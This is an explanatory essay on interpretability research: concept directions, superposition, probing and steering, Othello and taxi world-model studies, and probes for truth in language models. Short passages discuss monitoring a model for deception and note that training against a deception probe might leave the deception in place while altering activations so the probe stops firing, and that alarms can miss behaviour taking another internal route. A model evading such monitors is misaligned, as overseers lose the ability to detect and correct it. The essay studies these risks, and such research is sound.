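# Whether AI Systems Have Stable Internal Concepts That Can Be Used to Control Them

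## Concepts, activations and the levels at which one can intervene

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation with billions of constants called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the calculation predicts text well. Developers write the training procedure, but they do not specify what the finished network computes between a question and an answer, and for the most part they cannot say what it computes. Interpretability is the branch of research that studies these internal computations. Researchers keep finding patterns of activity in the network that correlate with properties people have words for, such as the truth of a sentence, the harmfulness of a request or the language of a text.

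These patterns matter to AI safety because, if one of them represents deception, a developer could monitor it while the model runs, or turn it down, instead of judging the model by its answers alone. But a pattern can track a concept on a few hundred test sentences without affecting what the network does. It can also shift when the subject matter changes, or stop working after further training. The question is therefore whether trained networks contain concepts stable and organised enough to use for control, and whether they work better for this than the underlying neurons and connections.

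*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. "Dog" and "words of praise" both qualify. A unit that matters to a network's computation but has no name in any human language might also qualify. This definition already implies some stability. The word "bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that lends money, but when it means a place that lends money, the concept should be the same one that appears in other sentences about lending.

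### What goes on inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. A series of layers then works on these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. Neither part replaces the list. Each computes an update and adds it:

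h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is a token's list of numbers after layer ℓ. This running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, and after the last layer the network converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one step of this calculation for one input. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way, a list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the activation space. Lengths, angles and averages work in that space as they do on paper.

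Inside the MLP, the network expands the stream into a longer list of numbers and applies a simple function to each one separately, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Each entry in this list is a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to reserve the word "neuron" for entries like these. In the residual stream, no operation singles out one entry from the rest. One could change the whole coordinate system with an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that read from the stream, and have exactly the same model. It is therefore better to ask what a direction in the residual stream means than what a single entry, such as number 1,207, means.

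### Concepts as directions

The idea that meanings lie along directions became prominent with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language programs assigned to words. In 2013 researchers found that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". The difference between a male word and its female counterpart seemed to point in roughly the same direction across word pairs.

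The linear representation hypothesis generalises this: networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. In its strong form it covers every concept, so that an activation h is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where φ₁ is the direction for the first concept and α₁ is how strongly that concept is present. In its weak form the hypothesis claims this for some concepts only. The strong form is in trouble, since researchers have found days of the week laid out in a circle. The weak form has a great deal of support and a different defect. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that no counterexample can ever refute it, because its defender can reply that this concept was not one of the "some".

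Elhage and colleagues explain why a network might represent concepts as directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take several layers to decode. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, within a simplified model of language, that learning to predict the next token produces linear structure. Lee and colleagues caution that such proofs apply to the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

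They also argue in their survey that calling a concept linear means little without specifying the model, the location in the model, the exact definition of the concept and the data. One set of word embeddings scored 75 per cent on a test of analogies like the one about kings and queens, but below 30 per cent on a larger test. Studies have used "gender" to mean two different things: the step from "king" to "queen" in one, and the bias in a sentence about a nurse in another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

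### More concepts than dimensions

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. If every concept needed its own dimension at right angles to all the others, 4,096 dimensions would hold only 4,096 concepts, which seems far too few for a model that can discuss specialised subjects in several languages. Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can exceed this limit. They trained tiny networks to represent five features (their word for the separate properties of an input) in two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

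This is superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions. It works because rare features seldom appear together, so their overlaps seldom matter. The overlaps can also be very small in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reaches a similar exponential count even when a linear operation must be able to recover each feature.

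Single neurons are hard to interpret because there are more concepts than neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Researchers do find neurons that respond to unrelated things. The shortage of neurons also complicates control. Neighbouring arms of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so pushing one unit along one arm also raises the reading on each neighbour by 0.31 and lowers the reading on the other two by 0.81. A real network has much more room, but Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, expect a milder form of the same problem, in which changing one concept may disturb others and several changes at once may amplify or cancel each other.

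Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a model has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so the existence of such neurons does not prove superposition.

### Finding a direction and moving along it

Suppose a network had activations of only two numbers, and suppose we fed it French and English texts. The French activations average (3,1) and the English ones (1,1). The simplest way to find a concept direction is to subtract one mean from the other:

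v = mean(French) − mean(English) = (3,1) − (1,1) = (2,0)

Dividing by the length gives the unit direction u = (1,0). All the information about language, on this evidence, lies in the first coordinate.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the concept from an activation a. The usual linear probe computes a weighted sum and squashes it into a probability:

p(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

The dot in w·a means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training sets the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples. In the toy case, w = (1,0) and b = −2 work. The French mean then has a score of 3 − 2 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, and the English mean has a score of −1, which gives a probability of 0.27.

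Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

a′ = a + αu

An English activation of (1,2), steered with α = 2, becomes (3,2), which the probe classifies as French. Researchers choose α by trial and error. If it is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, steering pushes the activation into regions where the network never operates. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered vision-language models towards correct object counts and found that, on every dataset, steering beyond a certain strength made the counting worse.

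Projection removes the component along the direction:

a′ = a − (a·u)u

This turns (1,2) into (0,2) and sends the French and English means to the same point, (0,1), removing the difference between the languages. Removing a concept doesn't necessarily make a network neutral about it, though. Here, zero is on the English side of the probe's threshold, so a later layer with the same threshold would treat everything as English.

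The result also depends on the choice of texts. If the French samples were more formal, and formality raised the second coordinate, the French mean might be (3,2). The difference would then be (2,1), and steering along it would produce both French and formality.

### Readable and unused

Suppose the later layers of the toy network use only the second coordinate. The probe can still distinguish French from English, but the later layers don't use that concept. Steering still moves (1,2) to (3,2), but the second coordinate stays at 2, so the output doesn't change.

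This happens in real models. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read the birth year of named people from Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts and the 4,096-number residual stream at layer 8. To test whether the model used a probe's direction, they took two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's component along that direction with the second person's. If the model used the direction, its prediction should move to the 1980s. An ordinary least-squares probe had the lowest reading error, 0.067 on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, but swapping along its direction left a squared error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as doing nothing. A probe with a penalty on large weights read the year less well (0.25), but swapping along its direction reduced the squared error to 7.1. A direction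 optimised for the swap reached 6.4, so even the best single direction only about halved the error.

The explanation is a short formula. Along each principal axis of the data, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, an axis along which activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a trace of accidental covariance. Take a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.0001: the weight is 1. An axis with variance 4 and a real covariance of 1 gets only 0.25. With the penalty from the Llama experiment, λ/n = 1.25, the weights become 0.00008 and 0.19, and the noise drops out. One might object that the researchers scored these probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to, which flatters the unpenalised one. They also ran a small transformer on an exhaustive set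 of inputs, where sampling noise cannot arise, and the same failure appeared.

An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way, by changing the output through a route that the network never uses by itself. Suppose the toy network has a third coordinate that later layers read but that stays at 0 for all French and English text. Swapping the English activation (1,2,0) with the French one (3,2,0) along the diagonal direction (1,0,1)/√2 gives (2,2,1). The third coordinate is now 1 and the output changes, so the diagonal looks like the direction that represents language, though no text ever set that coordinate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion as a combination of a disconnected direction, which later layers ignore, and a dormant one, which normally does not vary. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from that work in which swapping along one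 direction in an MLP cut the score gap between two candidate answers by 46.7 per cent. Swapping the entire MLP activation, which ought to cut the gap at least as much, widened it by 8 per cent. A steering result is still better evidence than a probe, but it needs its own controls.

### Representation engineering, and the choice of a unit

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) turned these operations into a general method and named it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes two steps, first identifying how a model represents a concept, then using that knowledge to change the representation and so the model's behaviour.

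For the first step, Zou and colleagues use linear artificial tomography. They write prompts that make the concept relevant, for instance by asking the model how much honesty a passage contains. For a process such as lying, they use pairs of prompts, one that calls for the process and one that does not. They record the activation at the last token for a concept, or at every token of the answer for a process. Then they take differences between pairs of activations and compute the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. Finding the direction requires no labels, though a few labelled examples help determine which way along it corresponds to honesty and which layer to use.

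The second step is to add the direction to the activations, subtract it or project it out. Another variant, the contrast vector, runs the same input under two opposed instructions and uses the difference between the resulting activations to shift the model's activations. This vector is specific to each input and worked markedly better than a fixed direction, but it requires extra computation for every answer. A third variant trains a small add-on to the weights so that the model produces the shifted activations on its own.

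Zou and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence this work can provide. Correlation shows that the activity and the concept occur together, and manipulation shows that changing the activity changes the behaviour. In termination experiments, researchers remove the activity to test whether the behaviour depends on it. In recovery experiments, they restore it to test whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. Most of Zou and colleagues' own experiments test correlation or manipulation.

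A concept direction is itself a pattern of neuron activations, a list of numbers that one adds to another list of numbers. Setting a single neuron to zero is a case of the projection formula, with u pointing along that neuron's axis. So "concepts" and "low-level activations" differ in the unit chosen for the intervention. That unit can be a neuron, a direction found from examples of a chosen concept, a feature, or a circuit. A feature is one of the units into which some method splits activations, and it should correspond to one concept. The best-known such method is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation.

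Top-down researchers start with whole concepts spread over many neurons and look for the activity that goes with them, leaving aside the lower-level mechanism. Bottom-up researchers start with neurons, features and circuits and use these to explain behaviour.

### Five tests

Whichever unit one picks, five questions decide how much it is worth for safety.

A concept is readable if a simple probe can predict it from activations on inputs the probe was not trained on. Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from the representation's use.

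If the model uses the activity that represents a concept, changing that activity should change the output in the way a change in the concept would. For example, moving a represented birth year by sixty years should move the model's answers by sixty years, so an answer that is merely different doesn't pass the test. Even when the test is passed, Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be all that the network stores about it.

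An intervention should be selective, changing the target concept without affecting other concepts or the model's general ability. Superposition and badly matched examples both make this harder.

A concept can have any of three kinds of stability without the others. Stability across contexts means that a direction found in short factual sentences still works in long conversations, in other languages and on other subjects. Stability across methods and random seeds (the random numbers that fix the starting point of a training run) means that different procedures, or the same procedure run twice, find the same direction. In the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, the least-squares probe and the causally optimised directions were nearly perpendicular, at 89.8 degrees apart, though the target could be read from both. Stability across further training means that a direction still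 works after the developer has trained the model further for ordinary reasons.

One test of a concept's stability is whether it survives training that targets the concept itself. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. Training might remove the deception, or it might leave the deception in place and change the activations until the probe no longer detects it. This kind of training needs a separate test because, unlike ordinary further training, it specifically rewards changes that stop the probe from firing.

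Which tests matter depends on the use. An alarm does not need selectivity, because it does not change the network. But if the network does not use the signal that the alarm reads, that signal may stop tracking the behaviour when conditions change. A steering direction must be both selective and used by the network from the start.

A concept is "structured" if the parts of its representation combine and relate in the same way as the things they represent. This is a stronger claim than that a direction exists. If the second coordinate in the toy network stands for formality, then (3,2) is formal French and (1,2) is formal English, and changing the first coordinate changes the language but not the formality. A network that stored each combination as an unrelated point could pass a test for "formal French" without having this structure. Structure also includes relations between concepts, so the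 representations of "mammal" and "animal" should reflect that mammals are a kind of animal.

In work that Lee and colleagues review, Llama-2-7B has one direction for the step from English to French and another for the step from male to female words. The two are at right angles under a suitable measure, as expected for properties that vary independently. Later work made this result less impressive, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Linear maps also match countries to their capitals well but companies to their chief executives badly, and the difference correlates with how often the two names occur together in the training text.

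## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

Researchers have used the game of Othello to study whether a network that learns only to predict sequences also builds an internal picture of whatever produced them, which the literature calls a world model. They used a board game because anyone can replay the moves and check what stands on each square. Most concepts in a language model can't be checked this way. A probe for deception, for example, can only be as good as the labels people attach to its examples.

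In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the player then flips the trapped discs, changing their colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns a square.

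### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nothing in the input described the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained copy. Memory alone could not explain this, because a second network, trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, predicted illegal moves just 0.02 per cent of the time.

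They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent or so they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at layer 7, compared with 26 per cent on the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on earlier activations that a single edit leaves unchanged. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's highest-ranked moves, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The edit reduced the average number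 of these errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive, because the network cannot have learned from its training games what to predict on such boards.

A probe with a hidden layer can do some computing of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe, rather than the network, might therefore have computed the board state.

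### Mine and yours

A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each square "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" or empty, instead of black, white or empty. This change raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75 per cent to up to 99.6 per cent.

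A little arithmetic explains the gap. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from them. A probe that reads m as "black" is right on black's turns and wrong on white's. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the nonlinear probes of 2022 succeeded.

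*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the released network and estimated how much of the board one can predict from where discs were placed, ignoring every flip. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5 per cent, below that baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6 per cent, achieving 92 per cent of the possible improvement over the baseline.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the residual stream at each layer, using the steering formula from the previous section. Flipping a disc this way cut the mismatches from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier method. Erasing a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for "flipped on this move", and subtracting it cut mismatches from 1.69 to 0.49.

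Anyone who had used linear probes to test only for black and white would have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. It did have one, but it represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which makes sense in a game where the same rules apply to both players. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto networks. The warning matters more for a concept like honesty, because researchers have no list of legal moves to check against and so may not discover that they have defined the concept wrongly.

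Later work has also read the board from other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct support for the hypothesis than the original work gave. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of the game at once and still read "mine", "yours" and "empty" linearly for each variant, though less accurately than in networks trained on one variant.

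### A board built from local rules

None of this explains how the network works out the board from the moves. A person would replay the game in up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a summer research programme, proposes that the model applies many independent rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board. One rule, roughly, shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the result. This fits the probe readings, which for a given square often go up and down from layer to layer before settling.

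The network also seems to work out moves from the board piecemeal. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each respond to a group of arrangements making the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99 (F1 combines the share of arrangements a neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct). Neurons of this kind in three of the layers covered 75 per cent of all the arrangements. The causal evidence is weaker, since switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15 points, so those neurons suppress moves.

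The report does not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside the rules, and it acknowledges that the network may be so large for its task that it has room for rules that would not fit in a smaller one. A reader raises a good objection in a comment beneath the report. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a machine carried out all those checks at once, an observer might see only unrelated rules, so a network that appears to use local rules could still be running an algorithm.

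The network could use these rules of thumb to compute the board, and the editing experiments show that later layers use the result. But Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were readable with the earliest layer at which the top-ranked moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, increasingly often as the game went on. Perhaps simpler cues suffice when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked in this phase, reducing mismatches from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to have at least two routes to its answer. An alarm based on an internal concept could miss behavior produced by a route that bypasses that concept.

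Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, internally represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of an internal model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal more than 99 per cent of the time.

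"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, the network should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different situations, it should recognise which continuations are legal after one but not the other (distinction). The paper applies these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some transformers were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. All of them predicted legal turns nearly 100 per cent of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection correctly in more than 90 per cent of cases.

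The table gives their scores for two of the taxi networks and for the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues released, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The last column gives the share of routes or games that stay valid when, at each step, the experimenters have a 10 per cent chance of replacing the network's move with the legal move it ranked lowest. A perfect model scores 1 throughout.

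| Network | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time when no detours were forced on it. The random-walk network coped with detours much better, but it completed only 51 per cent of routes when they were forced at 75 per cent of steps. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by its routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the network's distorted map.

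However, it now looks wrong to infer from the random-walk network's bad routes that its map was bad. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a direction inside the network for nearly every intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position at least nine times in ten. To test whether the network used them, the researchers took cases where the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for its actual position and added the one for another intersection, also one move from the destination but on a different side. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It did so in 8 per cent of cases with directions for random intersections, and never without the edit.

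Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to superposition. The directions for about 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, and each is on average only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far off, the signal for the current position weakens and the direction for another intersection can become stronger. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such rides hardly ever occur in the training data. Many of the mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. Adding the correct direction after each move partly repaired the network, raising the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent and success on detours from 63 to 72 per cent.

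The shortest-path network still does poorly in their analysis, with only 12.7 per cent of intersections meeting the same standard of readability. This measure is stricter than the average over rides that made the earlier probe look so good. Network design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large improvements on taxi routes from deeper transformers and hardly any from wider ones.

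### Orbits without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, approached the question through learning. If a network has an internal model of some domain, it should pick up new tasks in that domain in a way that fits the model. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets circling suns, and its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Newton's law gives the force on each planet as

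F = G m₁m₂ / r²

with m₁ and m₂ the two masses, r the distance and G a constant. The researchers trained the network further to output this force and then searched by computer for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems yielded five formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to Newton's law every time.

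Force may have been the wrong concept to look for, as black and white were in Othello. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn planetary motion properly once their design builds in three general assumptions, such as that nearby positions are similar. Those given a long stretch of the past then learn a model based on the shape of the whole orbit, like Kepler's ellipses, while those given a short stretch learn one based on forces, like Newton's. So the 2025 failure shows that one network had no usable law of force, but it may still have had some other structure.

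The same method gave worse results for Othello. Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board, trained a network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different move sequences leading to the same board. Their Othello transformer scored 0.703, and an untrained transformer scored 0.708. The trained network was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against the untrained network's 0.843. It tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as the same board. Random labels for whole boards are arguably a strange thing to learn, even for a network that represents each square perfectly. But across the architectures they tried, networks that scored better on this test also learned sensible new tasks better, such as judging which colour had more discs.

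### Telling a model from a collection of rules

For the purpose of control, a network has a structured internal model if it keeps one record of the situation, forms the same record when different histories lead to the same situation, and uses that record to produce its various outputs. In a collection of rules, each output depends on its own cues in the input, so there is no single place to make a change that affects them all.

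The best test of this difference is editing, which means changing one item in the record and checking whether every output that depends on it changes correctly, preferably in situations that training never covered. Editing also distinguishes networks that predict equally well. Moving the represented position worked in more than half of the trials for 94 per cent of intersections in the random-walk taxi network, but for only 15 per cent in the shortest-path network. Behavioural tests such as compression are useful warnings, but a failure can come from an error in locating a position on the map rather than from the map itself. In 94 of the failed compression tests that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network had represented the correct intersection after both routes. Learning tests measure whether the network uses the record for new tasks, and a network can fail these even if it passes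 the editing test.

A network trained on 20 million random games therefore has a concept of the Othello board that researchers can read and use to control it. The training data seem to matter a great deal. Random games and random walks cover situations that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid, and the networks trained on championship games and shortest routes did much worse. Human text is more like championship games and shortest routes, since people write with a purpose. When Vafa and colleagues gave language models a puzzle about seating three people, GPT-4 solved every fully specified case but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set with the same meaning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the test used only its answers, so it cannot show whether the fault lay in the model's internal record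 or in how the model used it.

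## True and false statements

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a game board that researchers can check square by square is a plain factual sentence, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", whose truth anyone can look up. Many researchers have searched for a direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones. If such a direction worked for every kind of statement, a developer could use it to check whether a model represents its own answer as false, even on questions that no human can answer.

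### Finding truth without labels

An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples, and people can only label what they know. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters can't spot. Either model might still represent the right answer internally. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to look for that answer without labels. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

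CCS takes a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The network processes both versions. The two activations differ because the last words differ and because one version is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training adjusts the probe to minimise this quantity, averaged over all questions:

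loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term 0, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. If p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most models didn't, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS's accuracy using the same model's activations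 went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so in this case the activations contained better information than the answers.

However, the loss doesn't refer to truth, so any property that belongs to exactly one of the two versions would satisfy it equally well, such as being "the answer most people would give". The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related criticism that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the versions, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

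### Truth, or something that goes with it

Training probes on labelled statements does not remove this problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a subject missing from their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

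They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. A probe that responded to a close association between "earth", "orbit" and "sun" would behave roughly this way.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* with this objection in mind. Some datasets follow a single template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". Others negate these sentences or join two of them with "and" or "or". The paper tests Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and the statements are so simple that these models almost certainly encode the relevant facts.

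A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect plausibility, since true sentences are usually also likely ones. Among the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the largest model gave to the text. Negation reverses this relationship, because the model ranks "France" as the most likely country even after "The city of Paris is not in". Among negated Spanish statements, the correlation was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset of text with no factual claims, ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this dataset separated true from false statements well where plausibility and truth coincide, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they conflict.

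The probes trained on truth transferred much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, with both "larger" and "smaller", classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish statements correctly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along the opposite direction to "smaller than" statements, so a probe fitted to one kind would be wrong about the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along a shared direction.

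Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They showed a model a few Spanish statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. When the new statement was false, they added the truth direction to its activations. They scored each response as the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and measured how much of the gap between the average scores for false and true statements the edit closed. For example, with invented numbers, if false statements average −0.4 and true ones 0.6, an edit that raises the average for false statements to 0.4 closes 0.8 of the gap.

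In the 13-billion-parameter model, using the difference between the means of true and false statements about cities and their negations to make false statements look true closed 0.85 of the gap. The reverse edit, which made true statements look false, closed 0.97. Directions from logistic regression closed only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its direction away from other features that overlap with truth. The tilt helps separate the examples but can move the direction away from the one the model uses.

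The control weakens this result somewhat, because adding the plausibility direction also made false statements look true, closing 70% of the gap. Plausibility and truth nearly coincide in the Spanish statements used for this test, so it separates the two less cleanly than the transfer tests do. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that researchers can't use simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from common belief. The distinction would matter most if a developer hoped to learn something that people don't already believe.

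### Conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal state should satisfy, at least to some degree, to count as a belief. It should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know, and coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out as true. It should also be uniform, meaning that the same representation works across subjects, which would let a researcher rely on a probe in a new domain. Finally, the model should use it. Accuracy or coherence alone is too weak a test, since many structures in a large network will satisfy either one, and CCS selects for coherence alone.

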